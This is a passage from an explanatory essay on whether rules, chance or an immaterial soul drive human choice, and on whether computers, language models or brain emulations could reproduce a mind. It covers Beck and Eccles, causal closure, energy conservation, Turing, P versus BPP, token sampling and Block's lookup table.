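Steps 1 to 4 are claims about physics and could be tested that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Beck and Eccles gave no further justification for step 5, the only step that involves a mind. It also describes a difficulty with step 6. Thoughts go with the coordinated activity of many neurons, but random events at separate synapses would produce only disorder. Beck suggested ways order might emerge, but the problem is unsolved. A mind could solve it by picking the right synapses, but it would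 need a great deal of information about Ruth's brain that Ruth doesn't have.

The small size of quantum effects is another problem. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke tested the proposal in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). According to the Faraday Institute's *a twin speaks on freewill*, his main result was that the brain withstands random disturbances thousands of times larger than quantum uncertainty. A chaotic network might still amplify a quantum event, but to use this, a soul would have to predict the event's effects amid many larger disturbances that it does not control.

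The proposal also changes quantum mechanics, which fixes the probability of each outcome regardless of what anyone wants. According to *The Eccles-Beck Approach*, altering these probabilities would in principle allow messages to be sent backward in time. The physicist Henry Stapp tried to avoid this in *Quantum Interactive Dualism*, which defends a version of Descartes's mind-body interaction in which mental effort leaves the probabilities alone. In his account, effort makes certain observation-like events in the brain happen more often, and in quantum theory, observing a state rapidly enough can hold it in place. Ruth's effort would keep her brain's plan for reaching the tea active for longer. Nobody has worked out in detail how this would happen in real neurons. By 2015 Stapp had moved closer to Eccles, suggesting that people's values bias the outcomes of quantum events.

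### How an experiment could detect a soul

If a soul changes probabilities, experimenters could in principle notice. Suppose a quantum event in Ruth's brain favours tea, and physical conditions give it a probability of 50 per cent. Whenever she wants tea, her soul raises this to 60 per cent. Over *n* trials, the standard error of the observed proportion (roughly, how far it tends to stray by chance) is

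√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 0.5/√*n*.

Particle physicists usually require five standard errors before they announce a discovery. The shift of 0.1 reaches that level when 0.1 = 5 × 0.5/√*n*, so √*n* = 25 and *n* = 625. In 625 trials, the event would happen about 312 times by chance alone, give or take 12 or 13, and about 375 times if the soul intervened. If the soul raised the probability only to 51 per cent, the experimenters would need 62,500 trials, which is still not many for a neuron that fires several times a second.

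Nobody knows which events a soul would act on, so it is hard to know what to count. Nor can anyone calculate the physical probabilities of those events precisely enough. Comparing tea mornings with coffee mornings wouldn't be enough either, because an event that helps cause Ruth to choose tea will be more common on tea mornings even if she has no soul. Experimenters would have to tell her in advance which drink to try to choose, and then rule out that the instruction had changed the event's probability by ordinary physical means, such as by altering the amount of calcium at the synapse.

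Suppose instead that the soul never shifts the frequencies. Ruth's brain gives her a 0.7 probability of choosing coffee, and her soul only decides on which mornings she chooses it. In the earlier description of her choice as a rule plus a random number *r*, the soul would supply *r*. The soul would then be the true cause of her choosing tea on Tuesday, but no statistician could detect its role.

But a soul that never shifts the brain's odds can't do much. If it preferred tea whenever Ruth's mother visited, Ruth would choose tea on those days more often than her brain's odds predicted. It also couldn't make several synapses act together more often than chance would. Any reason that leaves a trace in Ruth's brain could affect her choices only through the odds her brain sets. Derk Pereboom has argued that it would be a wild coincidence if free agents' choices always matched the odds that physics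 gives them. O'Connor can reply that the odds partly describe how strongly Ruth's reasons incline her, so the match is no surprise. But then nothing beyond the odds could help anyone predict her behaviour. A soul might still matter in other ways, by having Ruth's experiences or by surviving her death.

### Causal closure

Causal closure is the thesis that if anything determines a physical event, or its probability, physical causes alone do. If it is true, a soul can't do what Beck and Eccles proposed, though closure would still allow a soul that picked outcomes without changing their physical odds. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used closure to argue that non-physical causes are redundant. If events in Ruth's brain were enough to move her hand, her hand would have moved without her soul's help.

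Closure is supported by evidence but is not a law of physics. David Papineau has argued that the main evidence came from physiology in the first half of the twentieth century, when biochemists and neurophysiologists studied the insides of cells in detail and found no special vital or mental forces. That evidence is good, but closure could still turn out to have an exception.

Swinburne thinks nobody could be justified in believing in closure. Suppose a scientist concludes from an experiment like Libet's that conscious intentions come too late to cause movements. She has relied on what her volunteers said about their intentions. She should believe them only if their intentions helped to cause their words, but speaking involves moving the tongue, and she has concluded that intentions don't cause movements. The argument is a serious problem for people who think experiences are non-physical and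 have no effects. It doesn't work against physicalists, who think an intention is an event in the brain and so can cause speech without violating closure.

A dualist can also point out that neuroscientists have not traced the complete chain of causes behind any voluntary action. Alin Cucu thinks there is probably a conspicuous gap in this chain, which an immaterial mind might fill. But the chain may have no gap even though scientists have not traced all of it, and they have tended to fill similar gaps in their knowledge of the rest of physiology.

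### Conservation of energy

Leibniz objected to Descartes that a soul which moved matter would break the laws of conservation, and many philosophers still repeat the objection. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, give a careful version: if non-physical minds affected brains, energy would not be conserved in brains, but it must be conserved there, so non-physical minds don't affect brains. Energy is conserved in a region if any change in the region's energy equals the energy that crosses its boundary, just as the number of people in a room changes only when someone enters or leaves. Conservation therefore doesn't require the energy in a brain to stay constant, and brains use energy all the time.

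They accept the first premise but reject the second, citing a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918 and its converse. For systems described by the usual equations of classical physics, energy is conserved if and only if the laws governing the system are the same at all times, and momentum if and only if the laws are the same in all places.

A weight on a spring shows why. If the weight has mass *m* and speed *v*, and the spring has stiffness *k* and is stretched by *x*, the energy is

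*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

If *a* is the acceleration, the energy changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*) + ½*x*²(*dk*/*dt*). Newton's law for the spring is *ma* = −*kx*, so the first part is zero. What remains is

*dE*/*dt* = ½*x*²(*dk*/*dt*).

The energy stays constant as long as the stiffness does. But if a mind raised the stiffness *k* from 100 to 110 newtons per metre while the spring was stretched by 10 centimetres, 0.05 joules would appear from nowhere. Cucu and Pitts do the same calculation for a field, a quantity with a value at every point in space. They use it to argue against E. J. Lowe's suggestion that the mind could avoid creating energy by slightly altering the constants of nature inside the brain.

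Other attempts to save conservation fail too. Some dualists have proposed that the mind moves energy around without adding any. But energy can't vanish in one place and reappear in another without crossing the space in between, and if it did, conservation would fail in both places. W. D. Hart suggested that souls have their own energy, which they exchange with the body. But nobody can say what change in a belief would balance the energy of a one-gram weight moving at two metres per second. Others have claimed that general relativity abolishes conservation. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, Pitts (2019) treats non-conservation as a plain consequence of interactionist dualism, at least outside quantum mechanics. His calculations suggest that general relativity makes it harder for souls to act on bodies.

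Cucu and Pitts therefore recommend that dualists accept that energy is conserved except where a mind acts. If Ruth's soul acts on her brain at 8:03 but not at 8:02, the laws governing her brain change over time, and Noether's theorem gives no reason to expect conservation there. Anyone who insists that energy must still be conserved in her brain is assuming that no soul acts on it. The mathematician Leonhard Euler, who understood conservation laws well, believed that soul and body interact and was apparently untroubled by this consequence.

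The objection fails as a proof, but a dualist who gives this reply can't also say that the soul leaves physics undisturbed, and nobody has observed energy appearing in a brain. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they took in closely matched the energy they gave out. A nudge to a few synapses would have been far too small to detect. Cucu and Pitts think that looking for missing physical causes in the brain would be a better test than measuring its energy.

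Quantum mechanics might allow a mind to act without changing the energy, so Cucu and Pitts leave it out to consider the objection where it is strongest. Mohrhoff (1997), in *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws*, argues that even with quantum mechanics, a mind could not act without departing from the laws of physics. Beck and Eccles's mechanism also departs from them, because a mind that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.25 violates the law that sets it at 0.2.

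### What pairs a soul with a body?

In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could move a body that does. One answer is that causes often seem strange until people get used to them, as gravity did to Newton's critics. Kim raised a more precise difficulty. Suppose two people fire guns at the same moment and two others fall dead. The first gun is the cause of the first death because of its position and the path of its bullet. Suppose also that Ruth and her twin Anna both decide at 8:03 to lift a cup, and both of their arms go up. If souls have no location, Ruth's soul is no nearer to Ruth's arm than Anna's is. Kim argued that nothing could then make Ruth's soul the cause of one movement and not the other.

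Dualists can say that souls have locations. Menuge, for example, holds that the whole soul is present in every part of the body. Kim replied that if two souls could be in the same place, location would not tell them apart either, and that a soul that kept others out of its space would begin to look like a material thing. Other dualists say that each soul simply has the power to move one particular body, and that no further relation explains this. Chisholm's view would support them, since he thought that nobody can say what causation of any kind consists in.

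It is consistent to say that each soul is paired with its body for no further reason, but this leaves billions of pairings unexplained. Physics has unexplained facts too, such as the charge of the electron, but far fewer, and each one explains a great deal.

### Choices that depend on the brain

Changes in the brain can alter what people want as well as what they can do. In 2005, doctors at the Mayo Clinic described eleven patients with Parkinson's disease who became compulsive gamblers while taking drugs that imitate dopamine, one of the brain's chemical transmitters. The gambling generally stopped when they came off the drugs. Søvik gives many examples involving experience. People who lose the part of the brain that responds to red, for instance, have trouble even imagining the colour. In one experiment, players drew cards from good and bad decks. Their skin reacted differently just before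 they drew from a bad deck, although they could not yet say which decks were bad and kept choosing from them.

Dualists often compare the brain to an instrument. A pianist with a broken piano plays badly, but the damage is in the piano. The comparison explains lost abilities quite well, but it is less convincing for the gamblers, because a broken piano doesn't make a pianist like different music. A better reply is that the brain supplies desires and the soul chooses between them when they conflict. Søvik, who thinks souls are superfluous, accepts that a non-physical mind might need a complex brain to interact with before it could do anything. But if the brain supplies the desires, their strength and most of the information, the soul has much less to do than Descartes thought.

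The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield came to favour dualism after operating on epilepsy patients while they were awake and stimulating the surface of their brains with an electrode. He could make a patient's hand move, but the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He could also produce sounds, sights and what seemed to be memories. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he reported that stimulation had never made a patient believe or decide anything, and he took this as evidence that the brain did not supply these abilities.

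Later surgeons got closer. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that stimulating an area at the front of the brain involved in planning movements gave some patients an urge to move, and that a stronger current at the same place could produce the movement. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, further back. Their patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed inactive.

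An urge is not a decision, since people can resist urges, so Penfield's observation may still be true. But it is weak evidence for a soul. A decision probably involves many areas of the brain working together, so stimulating a few millimetres of cortex is very unlikely to produce one. And if Penfield had succeeded in producing a decision, the patient might just have reported that she had decided. In 1992, Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked volunteers to choose which hand to move while a magnetic pulse stimulated one side of the brain. When the volunteers responded quickly, they more often chose the hand opposite the stimulated side, and they did not notice the pulse's influence.

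### How does the soul decide?

Suppose Ruth has a soul, and it made her more likely to choose tea on Tuesday. We can still ask why the soul favoured tea, as we can with the homunculus that Minsky criticised. If its settled tastes and what it learned from her brain fixed its choice, then the soul follows rules, and part of her state *s* in the formula *f*(*s*, *x*) is stored outside her body. If nothing fixed the choice, it was chance in James's sense, but in her soul rather than her neurons. Donald notes that Stapp, himself a dualist of a kind, rejected Eccles's proposals partly because they introduced a "homunculus".

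Agent-causalists answer that acting for a reason is neither following a rule nor acting by chance. Ruth had tea because she had slept well and wanted something light. That reason did not force her to have tea, but it makes her choice intelligible, unlike a random twitch. Botham, following O'Connor, holds that only the agent causes a free action, although other things can contribute to it. Chisholm tried to explain Leibniz's phrase that motives may "incline without necessitating". He imagined an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not bring himself to stop someone from leaving $10,000 behind his garage. The official's motive inclines him without necessitating because he can resist making the bribe happen, even though he can't resist letting it happen.

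The example shows that a motive can have a limited effect, but a strict rule could produce the same behaviour. It also doesn't explain how someone chooses when they have good reasons on both sides. If Ruth had made coffee on Tuesday, she would have had a reason for that too, perhaps that she had a long day ahead. Her reasons explain why either drink would make sense, but not why she had tea rather than coffee. Agent-causalists can say that she settled it and that the explanation stops there. This is a claim about where the action came from. The action could still be undetermined, so the claim isn't an alternative to chance in James's sense. It also doesn't require a soul, because O'Connor and Steward can say the same of a person made entirely of matter. With or without a soul, agent-causalists would still have to explain why an undetermined choice is up to Ruth and not just luck.

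## Could a computer reproduce a mind that runs on rules and chance?

If no soul intervenes, rules and chance produce everything Ruth does. A computer follows rules, and engineers can connect it to a source of chance. Whether it could reproduce her mind then depends on what counts as a reproduction and whether anyone could find the right program.

### Turing's argument

In his 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued that a suitably programmed digital computer would behave like a brain. He relied on three premises:

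1. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints results, if someone programs it to calculate what that machine would do.
2. A brain is a machine of this sort, and its behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation".
3. The computer has enough storage and speed for the calculation.

The property in premise 1 is universality. If a programmer stores Ruth's four-state coffee table in a computer's memory, a program can look up the row for her present state and the column for the latest input, print the answer and record the new state. If the programmer replaces the table with one for a lift, the same program imitates the lift. Turing proved a general version of this in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that each of his abstract machines has a finite table of behaviour, and that a universal machine can read any other machine's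 table and do what that machine would have done. Imitating something more complicated requires a longer program and more storage, but the universal machine's design can stay the same.

Storage and speed were practical problems in 1951. Turing thought that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, which held about 165,000 binary digits. That would be about two megabytes, less than many phones use for one photograph. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had estimated the brain's capacity at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, but doubted that a machine would need more than 10⁹, far less than today's computers have, to hold a convincing typed conversation.

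Writing the program was the harder problem. Turing compared a programmer to someone on a desert island who has to write a book about family life on Mars, but is short of paper and wouldn't know what to write even with plenty of it. In the 1950 paper, he estimated that sixty people writing a thousand digits a day could finish the program in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He suggested writing a simpler program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then teaching it. Builders of language models similarly write a fairly short training program, which then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody could have chosen by hand.

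Turing said that a computer imitating a brain "will also be a brain", but a few lines later he said only that it would behave like one. His premises support only the second, weaker conclusion, which concerns behaviour, not process or experience.

### Eddington's objection

The physicist Arthur Eddington rejected premise 2. According to the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics, a particle does not have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so Eddington argued that nobody could calculate what a brain will do, even in theory. Turing mentioned this objection in a single sentence of his talk and did not answer it directly.

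Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, calls that sentence a loophole in Turing's argument, and the only place in Turing's work where he pointed to something physical that a computer might be unable to reproduce. At about twenty, Turing had written that the will could determine what atoms do in a small part of the brain, which is close to what Eccles proposed sixty years later. In his last year or so, Turing worked on quantum mechanics again. Hodges thinks he was probably trying to make it fully predictable, which would have closed the loophole.

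But the argument does not require exact prediction. If the laws of physics fix only the odds of Ruth's choices, and a program can calculate those odds, then a computer with a source of randomness could choose between tea and coffee with the same odds.

Turing had already used the standard of matching odds in 1950 to answer a different objection, that quantities in the nervous system vary continuously while a digital computer moves between separate states. He replied that a digital computer could not predict the exact answers of a differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, but could give the right sort of answer. Asked for π, the computer might choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

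Turing suggested a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at unpredictable times, as a source of chance. He added that neither was really necessary, because it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number. He did not think that a random element would make a machine intelligent, and said in the talk that the main problem was still how to program it.

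### What a random source adds

In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro studied whether a random source lets a computer do anything it couldn't do without one. They imagined a machine that reads an endless series of random digits, each of which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and prints a list of symbols. Such a machine can also compute a function, by printing each input with its output.

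Two runs of such a machine may print different lists, so they needed to define what it means for the machine to produce a particular set of symbols. They gave two definitions:

- On the strict definition, there is some chance greater than zero that the machine will print exactly that set, in any order.
- On the loose definition, the set contains every symbol that the machine has a more than 50 per cent chance of printing eventually, and no others.

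A number is computable if a program can print its digits to any length. The theorem is that if *p* is computable, a machine without a random source can list any set that meets either definition. A fair coin has *p* = ½, which is computable, so tossing one doesn't let a computer compute any new functions.

In the proof for the loose definition, a second machine, which has no coin, works through every possible series of tosses and prints a symbol once more than half of them lead to it. Suppose the first machine prints "tea" if either of its first two tosses is heads. After one toss, only half of the series lead to "tea". After two, three of the four do, so the second machine prints "tea". Any symbol with a more than even chance of appearing will appear in more than half of the series after some finite number of tosses, and no other symbol ever will. If the coin is biased, the second machine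 weights each series by its probability, which it can calculate because *p* is computable.

The same method works under the strict definition, with one more step. If the machine has a nonzero chance of printing exactly a certain set, some opening series of tosses raises that chance above one half. A programmer can build the results of those tosses into the machine and then apply the method.

The theorem can seem absurd, because tossing a fair coin forever would almost certainly produce a series that no program could print. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be put in a numbered list, and the chance that the series matches the output of any program on the list is zero. Phillips explains the proof in a set of slides, *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, and ends by calling the result apparent nonsense for this reason.

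The two facts are consistent because the theorem is about results that a machine has some chance of producing again. A computer that copies down its coin tosses will almost certainly print an endless series that no program prints, but its chance of printing any particular endless series is zero. So nobody could choose an uncomputable series in advance and use a coin to obtain it. The coin makes the computer's output unpredictable but doesn't help it answer a question that has a definite answer.

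A coin with an uncomputable bias would be different. Suppose the digits of *p* encoded the answers to a problem that no program can solve. A machine could toss the coin many times, use the proportion of heads to estimate *p*, and read off the answers digit by digit. The new power would come from the information stored in the bias, and the machine would use chance only to get at it. (Whether physics could contain uncomputable quantities is a separate question.)

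A computer can reproduce ordinary odds with a fair coin. Suppose it must pick coffee with probability 0.7 and tea otherwise. In binary, 0.7 is 0.1011001100…, and the computer can toss the coin to generate the binary digits of a random number, stopping at the first digit that differs from the corresponding digit of 0.7. If that digit is 0, the random number is less than 0.7 and the computer picks coffee. If it is 1, the number is greater and the computer picks tea. This takes two tosses on average and gives coffee a probability of exactly 0.7.

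No program can print a truly random endless series, but imitating a person does not require one. If Ruth reaches eighty, she will live through about 29,000 mornings, so her record of teas and coffees will be finite. For any finite record, there is a program that could print it.

### Does chance make computers faster?

A machine that works through every series of tosses may be hopelessly slow, since a thousand tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible series. The 1956 theorem does not cover speed. If a brain used chance to solve problems quickly, a computer without chance might need billions of years to solve the same problems.

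Chance helps with some problems. Suppose a computer has to check whether an algebraic expression, such as (*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − 2*xy* − *y*², always equals zero. If the expression is long, multiplying out the brackets can take far too long. But the computer can put in large random numbers for *x* and *y*, and if the expression doesn't always equal zero, the result will almost certainly be a number other than zero.

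Theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method that doesn't use chance. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method that uses chance and gives the correct answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running such a method 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the probability of error to less than one in a thousand, so the exact figure of 2/3 isn't important. Every problem in P is also in BPP, and *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes P = BPP, the claim that the two classes are the same, as widely conjectured.

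The main reason to believe the conjecture is a theorem that Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997. They showed that P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size, where a circuit is a network of simple logic gates built for inputs of one length. A computer could use such a problem to stretch a short random seed into a long series of digits that no fast method can distinguish from random ones. It could then try every seed and take the majority answer. Seeds of 20 binary digits would require about a million runs, which is manageable, whereas trying every possible long series is not.

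In July 2026, *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) described the question as unsolved. It reported that most computer scientists believe P = BPP, though "through clenched teeth". AI systems have since solved many famous problems in the field, but P = BPP appears still to be open in December 2026. Several of the new results are relevant:

- In October, OpenAI proved the corresponding claim for computers with very little memory, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post, reports. Chance does not increase the range of yes-or-no problems that such computers can solve. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) adds that OpenAI later released a computer-checked proof.
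- Later in October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. Researchers had used a version of it to derive weaker forms of P = BPP. Those derivations no longer support the conjecture, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that what people derived from the hypothesis may still be true. The refutation does not affect Impagliazzo and Wigderson's condition.
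- In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, using ideas from an OpenAI model, found a method without chance for linking all the points of a network as cheaply as possible, in time proportional to the network's size. Previously, only a method with chance was known to be that fast, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- Also in November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that an algebraic relative of P differs from an algebraic relative of NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives no technique for separating the ordinary classes, so it doesn't seem to bring a proof of Impagliazzo and Wigderson's condition much closer.

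The first and third of these results make it a little more likely that computers can do without chance. Even if P = BPP, a method without chance could be a million times slower than one with it and still count as fast. This matters little for imitating people, because an engineer can give a computer a source of chance. In practice, pseudo-random numbers nearly always work just as well.

### Copying Ruth's future and copying her odds

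Someone who wants a computer copy of Ruth might want it to make the same choices as she does, every morning for years. Or they might want it to have the same probability of making each choice as she has, given the same circumstances and past. Real chance rules out matching her future choices exactly, except by luck, and chaos makes it impossible in practice even if determinism is true.

Turing wrote in 1950 that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer's discrete states protect its own operation from such small errors, but not its predictions about the outside world.

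Chaos can make a copy of Ruth behave differently from her even when the two start out almost identical. Under the earlier rule, Ruth has coffee whenever her hidden number *x* is below 0.7. Suppose her number is 0.5, and a small measurement error starts her copy at 0.501. They choose the same drink for twelve mornings. On the thirteenth, Ruth's number is about 0.60 and the copy's is about 0.99, so she has coffee and it has tea. After that, their choices agree no more often than those of two unrelated people with the same habits.

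The copy still has the right habits. For almost any starting number, the rule gives coffee on 70 per cent of mornings in the long run. It also gives coffee after tea as often as it should, and the right number of runs of five coffees. The measurement error changed the drinks on particular mornings but not the overall pattern. Similarly, a forecaster can't predict the weather on 3 July next year, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

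This works only if the copy follows the right rule. If the programmer had used 0.6 instead of 0.7, the copy would drink coffee on 60 per cent of mornings, and measuring *x* more accurately would not help. To copy someone's odds, the programmer therefore has to be right about how the person works, but can be slightly wrong about her exact condition on a given day.

An observer might not notice modest errors of this kind. Over a hundred mornings, chance alone typically changes the number of coffees by four or five either way. An observer would need about a thousand mornings to have even a fair chance of telling Ruth from a copy with a 0.73 probability of coffee.

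### How a language model uses chance

Language models such as Claude and GPT combine a rule with a random draw, much as in the earlier description of Ruth's choice. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a score for every token that might come next. The scores depend only on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers set in training. A program then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

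Suppose the text is "This morning Ruth drank", and only "tea", with a score of 2, and "coffee", with a score of 1, are possible. The usual formula for the probability of tea is

*P*(tea) = e^(2/*T*) / (e^(2/*T*) + e^(1/*T*)),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the token with the highest score.

| Temperature | Probability of tea | Probability of coffee |
|---|---|---|
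| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| close to 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

At temperature 1, the program draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and writes "tea" if *r* is below 0.73. The formula doesn't work at *T* = 0, so at that setting programs skip the draw and choose the highest-scoring token.

The number *r* is usually pseudo-random and comes from a starting value called a seed. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. Dividing each by 16 gives values of *r* between 0 and 1, and with a cut-off of 0.73 these seven draws are six teas and then a coffee. Starting from 7 again gives the same drinks. Real generators take far longer to repeat themselves, but they work on the same principle. With the same seed and exactly the same scores, a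 language model will write the same text, so the process is deterministic. Readers would not notice if an engineer replaced the generator with a device that measures quantum events.

Even at temperature 0, users often get different answers to the same prompt. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

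Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can matter. A computer that keeps three digits will calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but it will calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Servers handle many users' requests together, and the number of requests affected the order of the additions. When two tokens had almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference could change which scored higher, and the rest of the answer then changed too. Other people's requests, which a user couldn't see, therefore caused differences that looked to that user like chance. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical.

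A language model therefore follows rules, draws at random and is sensitive to small disturbances, all of which may also be true of people. But this similarity is very general. A program that picks lottery numbers also combines rules with a random draw, and no one thinks it has a mind like Ruth's.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test of limited length without thinking. A large team would write down every sensible conversation that fits within the limit and store them all in the machine. When Ruth types her first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When she replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Every answer is sensible because a person on the team thought of it, but the machine only looks things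 up, and Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's.

The team could also list in such a table how likely Ruth would be to give each reply, and have the machine pick one at random using those probabilities. Within the time limit, the machine would then be as likely as Ruth to give each reply without working as she does, so matching behaviour doesn't guarantee matching the process behind it.

Nobody could build the machine. A conversation of a few minutes is about 1,000 characters long. With an alphabet of 30 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible strings of that length. Most are nonsense, but Shannon estimated that ordinary English has an entropy of roughly one bit per character, which would leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible ones. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

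Block's machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for sensible behaviour. The machine is a good counterexample to that claim, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence in machines people can actually build. A language model with a trillion weights can store only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so if it replies sensibly to remarks that nobody has made before, it must be working out its replies, though perhaps in a very different way from Ruth.

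### Copying the brain itself

A more direct way to match the process is to copy the brain. A whole-brain emulation would model a particular brain on a computer, including its neurons and their connections, and calculate their activity from moment to moment. If it included the right amount of noise, it could match Ruth's odds without anyone having worked them out.

Researchers have made most progress with small animals. In October 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple model in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active, as in a real fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of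 this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model gave only general commands, and separate software worked out how to move the legs.

Mammal brains are much harder to reproduce. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The project also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They based it on general data about mouse brains, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

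Missing information is a difficulty as well as size. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but nobody has yet turned it into a model that does everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, how hormones and other chemicals alter it, or how it changes with experience. Engineers now have a good deal of computer memory, but they still don't know most of what they would need to store in it to reproduce a brain.

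If someone emulated Ruth's brain accurately, the emulation would behave as she does for much the same reasons. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it had experiences. Some think experience depends only on how the process is organised, while others think a simulated brain would not experience anything, just as a simulated storm would not get anyone wet.

### Can anyone model a mind well enough?

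Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that no computer will match a human mind. They agree that the mind is entirely physical. But they argue that it belongs to a class of systems that nobody can model mathematically well enough to emulate, and that computers can run only mathematical models.

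Landgrebe and Smith think that brains, languages and economies are complex systems. In their sense, a complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, develops new kinds of parts and interactions, and behaves differently in different contexts. It also doesn't keep returning to the same range of states, so data about its past may be a poor guide to its future. Physicists can model the solar system well, by contrast, because it has few parts that matter and its laws stay the same.

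If they are right, chaos is not the only obstacle, and copying someone's odds may be as hopeless as copying her exact future. In the example of Ruth's hidden number, one rule governs her forever, but in real life she might move in with someone who buys only tea, or read an article about caffeine and sleep. Each event would change her odds, and a list of her past mornings wouldn't show by how much. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had much the same problem in new situations.

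A defender of Turing can reply that these changes have physical causes too. If the parts of the brain follow laws that a program can calculate, then some program reproduces how the whole brain changes, even if no one could write down an equation for it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would then be about whether people can find the program, not whether it exists. Turing acknowledged that nobody knew how to find it, but he expected that someone would.

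Landgrebe and Smith's most testable claim was that machines would not master human conversation, because its contexts are endlessly varied and often new. Language models have become much better at it than that argument suggests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was instructed to act like a particular kind of person, picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. The test was short, and passing as human to a stranger is easier than taking the place of a friend, but GPT-4.5 did this without anyone first producing a mathematical theory of conversation. The recent proofs by AI systems are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because mathematics has fixed rules and they accept that computers can do well in areas that do.

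They can answer that a trained model only captures patterns in its data and will fail when the world changes. People often fail then too, so what matters is whether machines will keep failing where people cope. They don't show where the limit lies. Their argument is also more persuasive against copying Ruth in particular than against building a machine that behaves as people do. A copy of Ruth has to get her odds right in situations she has never met, while a machine that only has to behave like some person can respond in any of the ways that people might.

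## Would an immaterial agent put human abilities beyond machines?

A soul would put Ruth's abilities beyond machines only if it affected her behaviour in a way that no program could copy, and a program could copy the effects of a soul with regular habits. Descartes nevertheless thought the soul made an obvious difference to what people can do, and he proposed two tests for detecting it.

### Descartes's two tests

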